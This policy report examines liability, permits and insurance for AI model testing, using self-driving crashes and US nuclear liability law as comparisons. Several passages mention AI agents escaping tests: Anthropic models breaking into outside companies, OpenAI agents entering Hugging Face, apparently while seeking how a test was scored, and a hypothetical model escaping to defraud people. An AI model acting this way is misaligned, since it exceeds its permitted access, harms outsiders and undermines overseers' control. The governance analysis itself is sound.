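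In December 2016, Uber began testing self-driving cars in San Francisco without a permit, and the California DMV revoked the registrations of its 16 cars. Uber trucked them to Arizona, which had no equivalent permit and whose governor welcomed them. An AI developer could move a test even more easily, since it needs only servers in another state or country.

A permit requirement like California's probably would not have saved Herzberg, since Uber obtained a California permit in 2017 and the rules allowed a single operator. However, the NTSB criticised Arizona's weak oversight, and the state suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash. Uber stopped testing on all public roads for about nine months.

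### Cruise's collision in San Francisco

The second case involved an empty self-driving car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. The human driver fled, so Cruise was the only party the woman could realistically ask for money.

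Cruise held permits for both driverless testing and deployment, so the collision is more like an accident during the staged deployment of an AI model than one in a closed laboratory test. The DMV suspended both permits on 24 October. It found the cars unsafe and accused Cruise of misrepresenting their safety, partly because, according to the DMV, the video Cruise first showed DMV staff ended before the dragging. Cruise kept its permit for testing with a driver. Because the permits were staged, the DMV could send the company back a stage without ending its research.

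| Paid to | Amount | For |
|---|---|---|
| The injured woman | $8m–$12m, reportedly | Her injuries |
| Federal road-safety regulator | $1.5m | Incomplete crash reports |
| Federal government, as a criminal fine | $500,000 | A false report |
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 | Withholding information |

The penalties come to about $2.1 million, all for what Cruise told regulators or failed to tell them. The suspension hurt Cruise far more than the penalties did. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. GM also cited competition and the cost of expanding, so the collision was not the only reason it stopped.

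### Insurance and permits in the two cases

Compulsory insurance made no visible difference to the victims in either case. Uber and GM could have paid without it, and Cruise's reported settlement was well above the $5 million of required cover. The requirement would have mattered if the tester had been poor. If a start-up with $1 million in assets had owed the woman $10 million, she would have collected at most $1 million without insurance and $6 million with it.

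There is also no sign that compulsory insurance made the companies more careful. No insurer is reported to have objected when Uber removed the second operator from its test cars, or to have asked how a Cruise car would respond if someone were underneath it.

The permits had a mixed record before the accidents. The DMV had approved Cruise's cars, and in August 2023 it persuaded the company to halve its fleet after a collision with a fire engine. This reduced the chances of a crash, but every car still on the road had the same flaw. After the woman was hurt, the DMV stopped the driverless cars in 22 days, while her settlement took months. No insurance policy could have restored Cruise's permits. AI developers currently face no threat of losing permission to test, and OpenAI made its own decision to restart its hacking tests on 7 July 2026.

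### Insurers are excluding AI

A rule like California's would work for AI only if somebody sold the insurance. Until recently, many companies had cover for AI by accident, because their policies did not mention it. Insurers call this silent cover. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found a mixture of explicit cover, silent cover and active exclusion.

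Insurers are now removing the silent cover. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for much of the US market, introduced an exclusion for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions during the year, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. By April, state regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests. Insurers may not use the exclusions they file for, however. AIG has said it has no current plans to apply its own.

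Some AI exclusions are very broad. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes a clause that removes cover for claims "in any way involving" generative AI that the insured used or is merely said to have used. A developer with that clause would have no cover if its model broke into another company's servers. The victim might keep its cover, because the developer used the AI and the victim did not. But CSIS describes an exclusion, proposed by the insurer W.R. Berkley, that applies to any claim involving AI use. If customers sued Hugging Face for failing to protect their data, a liability policy with that exclusion might not cover the claim.

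Dedicated cyber policies still generally cover security breaches that involve AI, so a victim may be able to claim for its own costs. Its insurer could then try to recover that money from the developer.

On 10 July 2026, one day before OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face, the Insurance Services Office confirmed that it was also drafting exclusions for agents. Even without an exclusion, CSIS notes, a policy may not cover an agent acting on its own if it covers the acts of a "user" and defines a user as an employee or contractor. In an interview for *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally says many companies have lost AI cover without realising it. Her company sells insurers the evidence they would need to price AI risk, so she has an interest in the problem, but the regulatory filings support her claim.

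### What developers can buy

The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance cover for emerging AI risks. That would pay for the $200 million loss in the opening example if the policy applies to tests and enough of the money is left after other claims. The policy's terms are not public, and OpenAI faces large lawsuits over copyright and deaths linked to ChatGPT.

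Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale warns that any single insurer, and potentially the whole insurance industry, may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident. Companies have a legal reason to list every risk in a prospectus, but insurance brokers broadly agree with this warning.

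Both developers have reportedly considered setting up a captive, an insurance company that they would own. A captive sets money aside for claims, which helps victims if the developer gets into financial trouble. But it adds little outside money unless it buys reinsurance (insurance for insurers), and nobody independent checks the developer's work. Any compulsory scheme would have to decide whether captives count. California would presumably treat them as self-insurance under its rules for cars.

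Specialist AI policies are much smaller. CSIS reports that Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company up to $50 million. Armilla covers risks such as hallucinations and poor performance. Testudo covers lawsuits against companies that use generative AI. An add-on from AXA XL does cover companies that develop their own models, but the risks it covers are data poisoning, infringement and breaches of the EU AI Act.

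None of these insurers appears to have published terms for harm that an unreleased model does to outsiders during an internal test. The existing products are also poorly suited to covering such harm. Munich Re's aiSure pays when a model performs worse than an agreed target, but a model that breaks into a real company during a hacking test may be performing far better than expected.

### Could insurers price a test?

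Insurers' greatest worry about AI is that one fault in a popular model could hurt thousands of their customers at once. According to aicentral's *The coverage gap*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not thousands of linked claims. Insurance works by spreading losses that are mostly independent, and losses from a single fault would be linked.

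A pre-release test mostly avoids this problem because one developer runs an unreleased model in a known environment, which an insurer could inspect beforehand. Tests should therefore be easier to insure than released models, although insurers have concentrated on the released ones. Exceptions include an escaped computer worm and a mistake by an evaluator that works for several developers.

Anthropic's first search also gives some evidence of how often things go wrong. It found six break-ins in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. If each break-in cost outsiders $500,000, a fair premium would be about $21 per run, or $3 million for all the runs. But if each run also had a one in a million chance of causing a $200 million loss, the premium would rise by $200 per run. Most of the premium would then cover disasters that have not happened yet, and no company has nearly enough experience to tell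 whether one in a million is right.

Insurers also struggle to assess what they would be covering. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that underwriters cannot properly evaluate frontier models that developers keep restricted, and so have to "price uncertainty rather than risk". Unreleased models are even more restricted, so a developer that wanted cover for its tests would probably have to give insurers the kind of access that Anthropic now gives METR.

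### The $2 million step again

In the opening example, spending $2 million on containment cuts the chance of a $200 million loss from 2% to 0.5%, which is worthwhile for a developer that can pay the whole loss.

If that developer must insure the full $200 million, and the insurer charges $4 million regardless of precautions, the developer gains nothing from the $2 million step and skips it. Compulsory insurance then makes the developer less careful, though it ensures that victims are paid.

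If the premium follows the risk, the developer gains $3 million from the step, as it would without insurance. But the discount would have to exceed half the premium to justify spending $2 million. A discount of a quarter would save the developer only $1 million.

The amount of cover matters just as much when the company has no other money to lose:

| Compulsory cover | Premium without the step | Premium with it | Saving |
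|---|---|---|---|
| $5m, as for California's test cars | $100,000 | $25,000 | $75,000 |
| $50m, the larger specialist limit above | $1m | $250,000 | $750,000 |
| $200m, the whole loss | $4m | $1m | $3m |

*Premiums equal the insurer's expected payments, and the insurer can see whether the company took the step.*

The step pays for itself only if the company must insure at least $133 million. Below that, the company would not take it even if a perfectly informed insurer charged a perfectly fair premium. A low limit also gives the insurer little reason to insist on the step. With $5 million of cover, the step would reduce the insurer's expected payouts by only $75,000, because victims bear any losses above that limit.

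### Do insurers police safety?

Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made the best-known case for relying on insurers in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012). Insurers lose money when their customers cause accidents, so they have a reason to find out which precautions work. Besides setting premiums, they can inspect, give advice, write safety standards, leave part of each loss with the customer and refuse to insure the worst risks. Ben-Shahar and Logue argued that insurers can sometimes do this better than government regulators, who do not lose money when they make mistakes.

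Fire insurers founded the US body that writes model fire codes, and car insurers funded the institute whose crash tests have influenced car design for decades. Insurers that share nuclear risks inspect the plants they cover.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that such cases are much less typical than enthusiasts suppose. Inspections are expensive, and an insurer that discovers a useful precaution cannot stop its competitors from copying it. Insurers often find it cheaper to raise premiums, exclude the risk or spread it across more customers. They can profit from insuring a dangerous activity as long as they charge enough.

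Cyber insurance, the closest market to AI testing, mostly supports the sceptics. CSIS describes a 2025 study in which Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and did not consistently enforce their security requirements. They may also have helped finance criminals by paying ransoms. CSIS argues that this record strengthens the case for insurance, because insurers failed for lack of shared incident data and ways to verify security, and governments could help provide both for AI. This seems too optimistic, because better data would help an insurer that wanted to check its customers but would not stop a competitor from winning those customers by asking fewer questions.

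Compulsory insurance could intensify competition among insurers to lower prices and loosen conditions. A company that buys a policy only because the law requires it will look for the cheapest one with the fewest conditions, particularly if it has few assets to protect. Insurers that covered AI tests jointly would have less reason to compete this way, though they might also charge more.

Inspections are more practical for AI testing than for ordinary cyber insurance, which covers a huge number of businesses, because only a handful of developers run the most dangerous tests. A $100,000 inspection makes no sense for a small shop's policy, but it would add only 2.5% to a $4 million premium.

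Insurers would still have to learn what to look for. Kenneally says standard cyber controls made no difference in 92% of AI incidents, so the usual questionnaire about passwords and backups would be a poor guide. Beazley's underwriters now ask structured questions about how companies govern their AI, and IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* found early signs that other insurers are examining customers' AI practices. But a developer can answer a questionnaire well and still unknowingly leave a connection open, as Anthropic and Irregular did.

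An insurer can also threaten to cancel the policy. Most companies that lose their cover can look for another insurer or carry on uninsured. Under California's rules, though, a company may not run test cars on public roads unless its cover is in force, so a company whose policy is cancelled has to stop those tests.

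## Nuclear power's capped liability and the AI plans based on it

US nuclear plants also need liability insurance to operate. Unlike California's rules for test cars, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 also makes reactor owners pay for one another's accidents and limits what they owe in total. In 2024, Cristian Trout, then an independent researcher, drew on the Act for two AI proposals, one for capped liability and one for government insurance.

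Congress passed the Act because electricity companies would not build reactors without affordable insurance, and insurers had no accident record to base prices on. AI developers have not waited for insurance, so the original reason for the cap is weaker for them. Congress last renewed the Act in 2024, and new reactors can now join the scheme until the end of 2065.

### Who pays after a nuclear accident

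According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), each site must carry as much liability insurance as insurers will sell, currently $500 million, and this insurance pays first. If the damage to the public exceeds that amount, the owners of all 95 covered reactors share the excess equally. They pay nothing towards this second layer until an accident happens, so the industry calls the payments retrospective premiums.

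| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Site insurance | A pool of private insurers | $500m |
| Retrospective premiums | Every reactor owner, up to about $158m per reactor | $15bn |
| 5% surcharge | The same owners, about $7.9m per reactor | $750m |
| Anything above about $16.3bn | Nobody, unless Congress approves more | Not fixed |

Suppose an accident does $3 billion of damage. The insurers pay $500 million, and reactor owners owe about $26 million for each reactor they own. The company whose reactor failed pays no more per reactor than the other owners, however careful they were.

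Victims of a very large accident could wait a long time for their money. No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor per year, so collecting the full amount would take about seven years.

The Act also directs the cost to the reactor's owner, which lawyers call channelling. An injured neighbour can still sue the maker of a faulty pump, but the owner's insurance and the industry's payments cover the claim, so the pump maker doesn't need its own nuclear insurance. Many other countries let victims sue only the operator. All ordinary US property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so the Act provides cover that people could not otherwise get. Insurers are now excluding AI too, but Congress has not replaced that cover.

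After a severe release of radiation, which the Act calls an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", owners must also give up most of their legal defences. They cannot argue that they took reasonable care, so their liability is close to strict. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, decides whether an accident qualifies. It must find both a substantial release of radiation and substantial harm beyond the site.

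### What the public received after Three Mile Island

In 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted down. Insurers quickly advanced living expenses to families who had evacuated, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. They also paid more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, and later settled a class action over economic losses. They spent about $71 million on claims and litigation, roughly half of the $140 million available at the time. The last lawsuit ended in 2003.

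Many of these losses were purely financial, and Hugging Face's investigation costs may be too. The nuclear insurance explicitly covers evacuees' reasonable living expenses, and a law on AI tests could likewise cover the cost of investigating a break-in.

The NRC decided that the accident at Three Mile Island was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, so the owners kept their legal defences, but the insurers paid anyway. This is a useful precedent for AI because it shows that insurance can cover ordinary accidents even if the strictest liability rules apply only to disasters.

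No accident has ever reached the second layer. The retrospective premiums are therefore as untested as the federal layer in launch law.

### How big is the subsidy?

Critics call the cap a subsidy because reactor owners neither insure against damage above it nor pay for that damage. Supporters reply that the Act gives victims a secure source of money at little cost to taxpayers. Both can be right, because the Act secures money only for damage up to $16.3 billion.

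Published estimates of the subsidy vary widely. In 1990, the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $22 million per reactor per year. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes reworked the calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3 million. In 2008, the Congressional Budget Office estimated roughly $600,000. The two academic estimates were extrapolated from what insurers charged for limited cover to much larger losses, so they depend heavily on assumptions about disasters that no American insurer has ever had to pay for.

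The value of the subsidy depends heavily on the assumed chance of an accident. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan involved three reactors and has cost the public more than $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the cap for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion, because each reactor counts separately. That would leave at least $42 billion uncovered. If a site had a one in 100,000 chance of such an accident each year, the subsidy would be worth roughly $420,000 a year. If the chance were one in 10,000, it would be worth roughly $4.2 million a year.

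### Why reactor owners still take care

Liability gives an owner little reason to prevent a $3 billion accident, since the other owners would pay nearly all of the second layer. But the owner would lose its reactor, and the NRC can shut down an unsafe plant before an accident. Owners must also carry at least $1.06 billion of insurance for their own sites, mainly so they can afford the clean-up.

Private bodies add to this pressure. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells the $500 million policies, employs nuclear engineers to inspect plants and adjusts premiums based on what they find. The plant owners' mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, requires them to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which also inspects plants. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes how the Institute once got a power company's two top executives dismissed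 by showing its unheeded warnings to the board and the NRC.

In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) credits insurers with much of a more than tenfold fall in critical safety incidents at US nuclear plants. Government inspectors were also monitoring those plants, so it is hard to know how much of the fall was due to insurers.

AI developers risk neither their equipment nor a licence when a test goes wrong, so copying only the nuclear cap would weaken their incentive to take care without adding another. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, point out that a cap on liability does not limit the harm. They suggest enforcing better safety practices through federal certification and offering the cap as a reward to companies that take part.

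Under the Price-Anderson Act, the US government covers the entire liability of companies that run the Department of Energy's nuclear facilities, currently up to $16.6 billion, but can fine them for breaking safety rules. Their directors and employees can face criminal penalties for knowing and wilful violations. A similar arrangement would suit private evaluators working for a government, because victims' compensation would not depend on the evaluator's wealth and the evaluator would still face penalties for breaking safety rules.

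### Trout's first proposal: capped liability and compulsory insurance

Trout's first proposal applies to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have caused them. The law might define them by the money lost, the type of technical failure, the kind of threat (such as a biological weapon) or the target (such as a power grid). The developer would be strictly liable for the resulting harm, up to a limit, and would have to carry insurance. Nobody else would be liable to the victims.

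Trout argues that a cap need not reduce what victims get, because a company's wealth already limits what it can pay. If the law sets the cap well above the company's likely wealth and requires the company to insure up to that amount, victims can collect more than they could without the scheme. He also doubts that a cap much above, say, $200 billion would make anyone more careful. A cap near that figure would not affect claims from tests like those of 2026, so for testing, strict and exclusive liability matter much more than the cap.

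Exclusive liability would spare victims from working out whether Anthropic or Irregular was to blame, and it would protect small evaluators from ruin. Trout would place the liability on developers because they can usually prevent accidents most cheaply, particularly as models become more autonomous. This argument is less convincing for AISI's test, because Anthropic would owe the victims all the compensation even though AISI had chosen to leave internet access open. Anthropic would need a contractual right to recover some of the money, or at least to inspect the test beforehand.

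Trout's later paper, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), would require only a few leading developers to insure, for about $2 billion or more each, and only against named catastrophic risks. They could not use captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure. Trout is also more cautious about the cap, accepting that it could make developers less careful, though probably not by much if it is high.

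By then Trout had joined the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance and could benefit from a bigger market. The company did not fund the research. A policy limited to catastrophes would exclude most break-ins like those of 2026, unless it counted near misses as catastrophes.

### His second proposal: a government layer with a price

Some disasters could be too large for any insurer to cover. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) therefore proposes requiring developers to buy an indemnity from the government. The scheme would cover models trained with more than a certain amount of effective computing power (the number of calculations, adjusted for improvements in algorithms), and developers would pay a fee for each training run.

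Trout's main complaint about the old nuclear scheme is that the government set indemnity fees by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by a fixed amount. Training staff better did not lower an owner's fee. Trout wants fees based on risk, which would require someone to estimate that risk.

A government agency would estimate how bad various disasters would be, and experts would estimate how likely they are in a regular survey. The survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert gives an answer and also predicts how the others will answer. The method rewards answers that are more common than the experts predicted.

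Suppose the survey asks whether a certain kind of model has more than a 1% chance of causing a certain disaster within a year. On average, the experts predict that 20% will say yes, but 30% do. The score for an answer is the logarithm of its actual share divided by its predicted share:

- A yes earns ln(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41.
- A no earns ln(0.70/0.80), or about −0.13.

Experts also earn points for accurate predictions. The idea is that people who hold an opinion tend to expect it to be more common than other people do. An expert who expects most others to be honest therefore does best by answering honestly too.

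Developers would take part in the survey used to set the fees, although they would want the fees to be low. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answers when calculating that developer's fee, surveying mostly independent experts, and fining anyone who colludes. The government would also use the fees to match developers' spending on safety research, and would match more generously when several developers support a project.

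The method has two weaknesses as a way of pricing tests. First, it rewards experts for answering honestly, but they can all be honestly mistaken. No survey of Anthropic's or Irregular's staff would have found the open internet connection in their tests. Second, the fee would depend on how much computing went into training the model, so sealing a test network wouldn't lower it. Unless the fee also reflects a developer's precautions, Trout's scheme would have much the same fault as the old nuclear fees. A fee for each dangerous test, set after an inspection, would be more useful for tests.

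### The $2 million step with a government layer

In the opening example, spending $2 million on containment cuts the chance of a $200 million loss from 2% to 0.5%. For a developer that can pay the whole loss, that lowers the expected loss by $3 million.

Now suppose the developer pays only the first $100 million and the government covers the next $100 million at no charge. Taking the step cuts the developer's expected payment from $2 million to $500,000. This $1.5 million saving is less than the step costs, so the developer doesn't take it. The other $1.5 million of benefit would go to taxpayers.

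A $100 million cap with no government money would affect the developer in the same way. The only difference is that victims, rather than taxpayers, would bear the second $100 million.

A fee can restore the incentive if it follows the risk:

| Who covers the second $100m | Saving on the first $100m | Saving on the second | Total saving | Takes the $2m step? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government, free | $1.5m | None | $1.5m | No |
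| Government, for a flat $1m fee | $1.5m | None | $1.5m | No |
| Government, for a fee equal to its expected loss | $1.5m | $1.5m | $3m | Yes |
| Five developers, in equal shares | $1.5m | $300,000 | $1.8m | No |

*The fee in the third row falls from $2 million to $500,000 when the developer takes the step. The last row shows only the saving of the developer that runs the test.*

The fee does not have to be very accurate, because the developer takes the step as long as doing so lowers the fee by more than $500,000. Even if the government estimated the risk at half its true size, the fee would fall by $750,000. But the government does have to know whether the developer took the step.

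The last row applies the nuclear industry's shared payments to AI. The developer running the test still skips the step, but the other four would together save $1.2 million if that developer took it, so they have a reason to insist. If only three developers shared the second layer, the one running the test would save about $2 million, just enough to pay for the step. Benjamin Gil Friedman's plan for "shared residual liability", described in Oxford Law Blogs (2025), relies on similar pressure between AI companies. Raising as much money as the nuclear industry would be difficult because AI has only a handful of leading developers, while nuclear power has 95 covered reactors. Five developers would need to find $3 billion each to match the reactor owners' $15 billion.

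A correct fee also brings back the problem from the opening section, where a developer that faces $3 million in costs cancels a test worth $2.5 million to it and another $5 million to the public. The government could solve this with a fixed $1 million grant for running the test. The grant would be the same whether or not the developer took the step, so the developer would still have its full $3 million reason to take it.

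### Setting a price without past losses

The obvious objection is that nobody can set a fair fee for a disaster that has never happened. Trout quotes Schwarcz and Wolff, critics of cyber insurance, who think insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in a way that makes companies safer.

His best counterexample comes from nuclear power. A 1981 study inferred from insurers' premiums that they expected about one serious reactor accident in every 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The latest government-commissioned report at the time had estimated one in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual events found that the insurers had been closer. This is encouraging, but insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk, so they may just have been cautious. The figure also covers only how often a reactor core would be damaged, while the fee depends on how much the public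 would lose as well.

Insurers have done much worse with risks they did not think about. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, US commercial policies typically covered terrorism at no extra charge, and the attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion. Trout concludes that insurers can price an uncertain risk reasonably well once they have noticed it.

One way to make insurers notice severe AI risks is to ask them to estimate their losses from hypothetical disasters. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes copying the US Treasury's exercise for terrorism. According to AI Frontiers, which published the article, the Treasury describes one attack in detail each year and insurers estimate what it would cost them. An AI version would help insurers estimate the size of a loss more than its probability.

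Investors might provide another estimate of the risk. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) suggests catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. The interest they demand would show how likely they think the disaster is. But investors would know even less than an insurer about what happens inside a lab, unless the developer opened its tests to inspection.

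Trout considers pricing the critical challenge. He is now working on a federal scheme for AI disasters that cost more than about $10 billion. On his page for the research programme MATS (MATS's *Cristian Trout*), he warns that a badly designed scheme would "simply be a subsidy for AI companies".

### Large developers gain most from a cap

A cap is worth more to a company with more to lose. Suppose the law limits liability for the uncontained test to $100 million and requires every tester to insure for that amount. A large developer's expected cost falls from $4 million to $2 million. A firm with $50 million in assets, which previously expected to pay only $1 million, must now pay a $2 million premium.

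Charging the small firm more is reasonable, since it had been leaving most of the risk with outsiders. The large developer's $2 million saving is much harder to justify. Compulsory insurance without a cap would make the small firm pay to insure its risk without giving the large developer a saving.

Real premiums could be far higher than these. The average premium for a site with one reactor is about $1.1 million a year, or 0.2% of the $500 million of cover. Insurers told Trout that AI catastrophe cover might cost 6% to 10% of the limit, so a $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. He thinks the leading developers could afford that. In 2024 he also argued that the industry would tend towards monopoly anyway, but that is a weak reason for making it more concentrated. He later made a better suggestion, that if the rule ever applied to smaller developers, the cover required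 of them could depend on how much they do.

Nuclear law requires less of small reactors. A reactor below 100 megawatts needs no more than $74 million of insurance and is exempt from the retrospective payments. The government covers damage above the insurance, up to a total of $560 million. This is reasonable for reactors because a small one generally contains less radioactive material. But a small AI company can run a model as dangerous as a large company's, so an AI rule should depend on the test rather than the size of the company.

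Captives could also favour the largest companies. If those companies insured themselves, outside insurers would have too few customers left to spread the risk, and smaller developers might pay more or find no cover at all. Trout would rather have the leading developers form a mutual, as the reactor owners did. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Cristian Trout, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani, 2026), the latest version of the idea, proposes that the mutual should enforce safety standards and have its members review one another's incidents. Members would have a strong reason to be strict with one another, since they would share the cost of any member's accident. They would also be competitors, so somebody independent should decide whether a new company can join and on what terms.

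Any cap would face political resistance. In October, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reported that the Trump administration has embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety.

### Does a near miss count?

Near misses could supply some of the missing data. The 1992 nuclear review used actual reactor events to estimate the chance of much worse ones, and the same method could work for AI tests. Anthropic's first search found six break-ins in 141,006 runs. If one break-in in 50 could have led to a $200 million loss, the chance of such a loss would be about one in 1.2 million runs. The one in 50 is a guess, but inspectors could improve it by studying how far each model got and what stopped it. Developers can also repeat a dangerous test in a sealed copy of the environment, which is much less expensive than repeating a reactor accident.

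Trout's liability rule might also cover a near miss, depending on what "easily could have caused" means. Many companies download models from Hugging Face, so the July break-in might count as a Critical AI Occurrence if OpenAI's agents could easily have planted malicious code in those models. If the agents were only looking for how a test was scored, OpenAI would argue that a catastrophe was never likely. A court could take years to settle the question, so it would be better to let an agency decide, as the NRC does for reactor accidents.

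If the break-in did count, OpenAI would be strictly liable for the harm that resulted but would owe nothing for the catastrophe that did not happen. Hugging Face would no longer have to prove carelessness, though the law would still need to count investigation costs as harm.

A test that nearly caused a disaster but hurt nobody would therefore cost the developer nothing in damages, even if it was far more dangerous than one that deleted a few records. The price of future cover could still rise, but that would give the developer a reason to hide the near miss. Suppose that reporting it would add $1 million to the developer's fees, and that there is a 25% chance somebody would discover it anyway. The penalty for hiding it would have to be more than $4 million to make reporting cheaper.

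## Uncapped strict liability or protection through certification

Trout's capped strict liability follows the bargain in nuclear law, where owners give up most of their defences in exchange for a limit on what they owe. *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), a model bill for state legislatures, proposes strict liability without a limit. It comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) would instead protect developers from some lawsuits if they pass private safety audits. Neither plan includes compulsory insurance or public money, but both leave a developer liable for at least some of the harm its own tests do to outsiders.

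### Which disasters the model bill covers

Only frontier developers would be liable under the model bill. These are companies that develop or control a frontier model and have carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ calculations, a number each state could change. The harm must also be catastrophic, which means at least one of the following:

- 100 deaths;
- substantial injury or illness of 500 people;
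- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- more than $1 billion of property damage.

The bill counts total harm over 12 months, so a series of smaller accidents could qualify. Early victims might not know for months whether they could sue under the bill, though they would have six years to do so after discovering their injury.

None of the break-ins disclosed in 2026 is known to have come close to these thresholds. The $200 million loss in the opening example would also fall short if it were ordinary property damage, so victims would still have to prove negligence. But the infrastructure category has no minimum sum, so the developer would probably be strictly liable if the test caused the same loss by shutting down a power grid.

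The thresholds also mean that victims have to prove the developer was careless if an accident causes $900 million of property damage, but not if it causes $1.1 billion. A companion bill, which Tsalidis describes in *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. That might help victims of smaller accidents, but they would normally have to show that the model was defective.

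### Internal tests and the missing word

The model bill does not mention internal tests, but it is better read as covering them. The clause that creates the liability applies to all catastrophic harm caused by a frontier model, released or not, and one victim living in the state is enough. A developer's lawyer could still argue that an unreleased model is not covered, because the bill classes the "development, training, and release" of a frontier model as abnormally dangerous, and the "and" could mean that all three are required. A legislator could remove the doubt by adding the word "testing".

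The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) supports strict liability partly because victims can't prove carelessness when the evidence is inside the developer's lab. Hugging Face is an exception, because OpenAI published so much. The companies that Anthropic's models entered are more typical, since some did not know about the break-ins until Anthropic told them. Strict liability would help them only partly, because they would still have to prove which model caused the damage, and the lab has that evidence too.

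Victims could sue individually or as a class. A state attorney general could ask for court orders and penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no limit where the disaster involved critical infrastructure. Damages have no cap, but the developer's wealth limits what victims can collect. If a developer with $1 billion caused a $5 billion disaster, at least $4 billion would go unpaid unless it had bought insurance voluntarily. Under the launch scheme, with the figures used earlier, insurance and the federal layer would cover $4.1 billion, provided Congress approved the federal money, and the developer could pay the remaining $900 million.

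### The ban on indemnities

Developers often use contracts to pass liability to smaller companies that build on their models, according to the bill's findings. The bill would therefore void any contract that requires someone other than a frontier developer to "indemnify, defend, or hold harmless" a frontier developer for this liability.

For testing, this is mostly a good rule, since a small evaluator could not afford to cover a large developer's losses. The developer could still promise to cover the evaluator. The bill also overrides contract terms that limit claims under it, so a cross-waiver would not stop an evaluator from suing over its own losses in a catastrophe.

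But the wording seems to ban liability insurance as well. An insurer is not a frontier developer, and a liability policy is a contract to indemnify and defend the insured. A court might well avoid that result, because the bill's findings are plainly about smaller businesses. Still, no insurer would want to sell a $2 billion policy that a court might declare void. One sentence exempting insurers would fix this. Without that exemption, the bill could leave victims of a catastrophe with less money than they would get under a weaker law.

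The bill exempts evaluators from strict liability but leaves them open to ordinary negligence claims. This protects them less than Trout's plan, under which only the developer would owe victims anything. If an evaluator's open internet connection caused a catastrophe, victims could collect full damages from the developer without proving fault, or sue the evaluator and prove negligence. The bill gives the developer a right to recover a share from other developers but not from the evaluator, so the developer might have to rely on ordinary state law to recover anything from the evaluator.

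### How Ball's certificates work

Under Ball's plan, a government commission would license several private regulators to write safety and security standards. Developers that voluntarily joined would be audited every year and, in return, would be protected from tort claims for harm done by people who misused their models. A developer would lose this protection if it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if its regulator withdrew its certificate.

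Developers could all pick the most lenient regulator. Ball answers that the commission could revoke that regulator's licence, which would remove protection from every developer it had certified. That threat would give developers a reason to avoid a lax regulator, but the commission might be reluctant to carry it out because doing so would punish companies that had done nothing wrong.

Ball compares AI to the telephone network. People who lose money to telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and he thinks making AI developers pay for everything people do with intelligence would be as unreasonable as letting those victims sue. He also objects that judges and juries with no expertise would write the first safety standards. He points out that only about half of the money from tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries.

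The telephone argument doesn't work for a test, because there is no customer to blame, and Ball accepts this. More than a year before the Hugging Face break-in, he imagined an OpenAI model escaping from a test of its autonomy and defrauding people online, and wrote that OpenAI "could and likely should face tort liability". His plan keeps developers liable for harm from their own use of their models, including when a model escapes from an internal deployment.

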